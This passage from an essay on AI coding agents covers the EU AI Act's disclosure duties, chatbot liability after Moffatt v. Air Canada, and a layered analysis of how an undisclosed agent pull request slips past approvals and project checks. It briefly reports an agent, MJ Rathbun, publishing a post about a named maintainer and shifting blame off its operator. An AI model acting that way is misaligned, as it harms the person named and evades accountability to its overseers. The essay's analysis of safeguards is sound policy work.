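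A customer-service chatbot clearly falls under it, but it is less clear whether a coding agent does. The agent's maker can argue that the product is meant to interact with the programmer, who already knows it is AI, and that any contact with a maintainer is incidental. The Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what the provider says in its instructions and advertising, which helps that argument.

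The argument is weaker if the provider advertises an agent that opens pull requests and answers review comments. Such an agent converses with the maintainer, and it is hard to see how "interact directly" could exclude that. The same is true of an agent that emails people. But if a person reads the agent's draft and sends it, the recipient is arguably dealing with that person, and the first paragraph probably doesn't apply.

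The duty also falls on the provider, but the person who deletes the "Generated with" line is usually the operator. Someone who assembles an agent and puts it into service under their own name could count as a provider, and the Act's exemption for free software doesn't cover Article 50. The operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun might therefore have this duty, if the Act applied to them at all, but an authority would have to find them to enforce it.

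The second paragraph requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that machines can detect, although systems already on the market got extra time to comply. Editing or copying text can easily remove the marks. The fourth paragraph requires disclosure for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. This rule might cover a blog post like the one about Shambaugh, but not an ordinary pull request.

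None of this would have helped Pike, because the email he received already said that an AI system had sent it. A duty to disclose helps recipients decide what to do with a message, but only after it has arrived.

### Who answers for what an agent says

The best-known early ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because, according to another page of its website, the discount couldn't be claimed after travel. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars,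 including interest and fees.

The same reasoning counts against MJ Rathbun's claim that its operator was only partly responsible. If a company can't blame the chatbot on its website, an operator will struggle to blame an agent that he started and could have switched off.

But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easier than most of the cases here. Everyone knew the chatbot was the airline's. Moffatt was a customer, so the airline owed a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. Moffatt also lost a definite sum by relying on what the chatbot said. A maintainer who spends an evening on a useless pull request has no contract with the sender and has lost only time, for which courts are unlikely to compensate her.

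Somebody whose computer breaks because of a merged change might lose more, but open-source licences normally disclaim liability for faults. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but it excludes free software developed outside commercial activity and doesn't cover lost working time. If an agent publishes false claims about a named person, defamation law may protect that person without any contract. Shambaugh would still have needed to name the operator in court.

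### One undisclosed pull request, layer by layer

Suppose the hotel's programmer tells his agent to get bookings working for 29 February. The agent fixes the date library and submits the change to the library's project from his ten-year-old GitHub account. He has turned off the line that says an agent wrote the change. The fix accepts 29 February in every fourth year, including 1900 and 2100, which aren't leap years. The project's tests don't cover those years.

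| Layer | What could stop the pull request | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model asks whether he wants to contact the project, or an approval step holds the command | He has turned approvals off, or clicks yes |
| GitHub | The project accepts pull requests only from collaborators | It is his only open one, so a cap has no effect |
| Project | He isn't on a Vouch list, or nobody signs the contributor agreement | He asks for a sponsor, or signs without reading the patch |
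| Law | Nothing, before the merge | An authority or court could act only later, and only if someone complains |

The developer's rules apply first, before the agent has contacted anyone. The programmer asked for working bookings and didn't ask the agent to contact strangers, so a model that followed its developer's rules closely might stop and check with him. He could then decide whether to send the fix, but he probably wouldn't notice the mistake about 1900, since his hotel takes no bookings for that year.

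A collaborators-only setting would block the fix, but it would also block a correct one. Even a project with a cap would treat him as a trusted contributor if it automatically exempted old accounts.

A project policy like LLVM's requires him to have read and labelled the code, and he has done neither. The maintainer can't see that. She could ask why the patch ignores the leap-year rule for centuries, and if he answers himself, she will quickly learn that he doesn't know. If he passes the question to his agent, it may correct the patch within a minute, and she will have a good fix from somebody who still doesn't understand it. AutoGPT's coverage rule would make the agent add tests, but they could easily repeat its mistake.

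If she merges the patch without ever asking, Article 50 might mean that the agent's maker should have designed it to identify itself. That would give her grounds for a complaint, but a complaint wouldn't correct the calendar. The programmer's real account would at least lead her to someone she could ask for help. Shambaugh had no such lead for the first six days.
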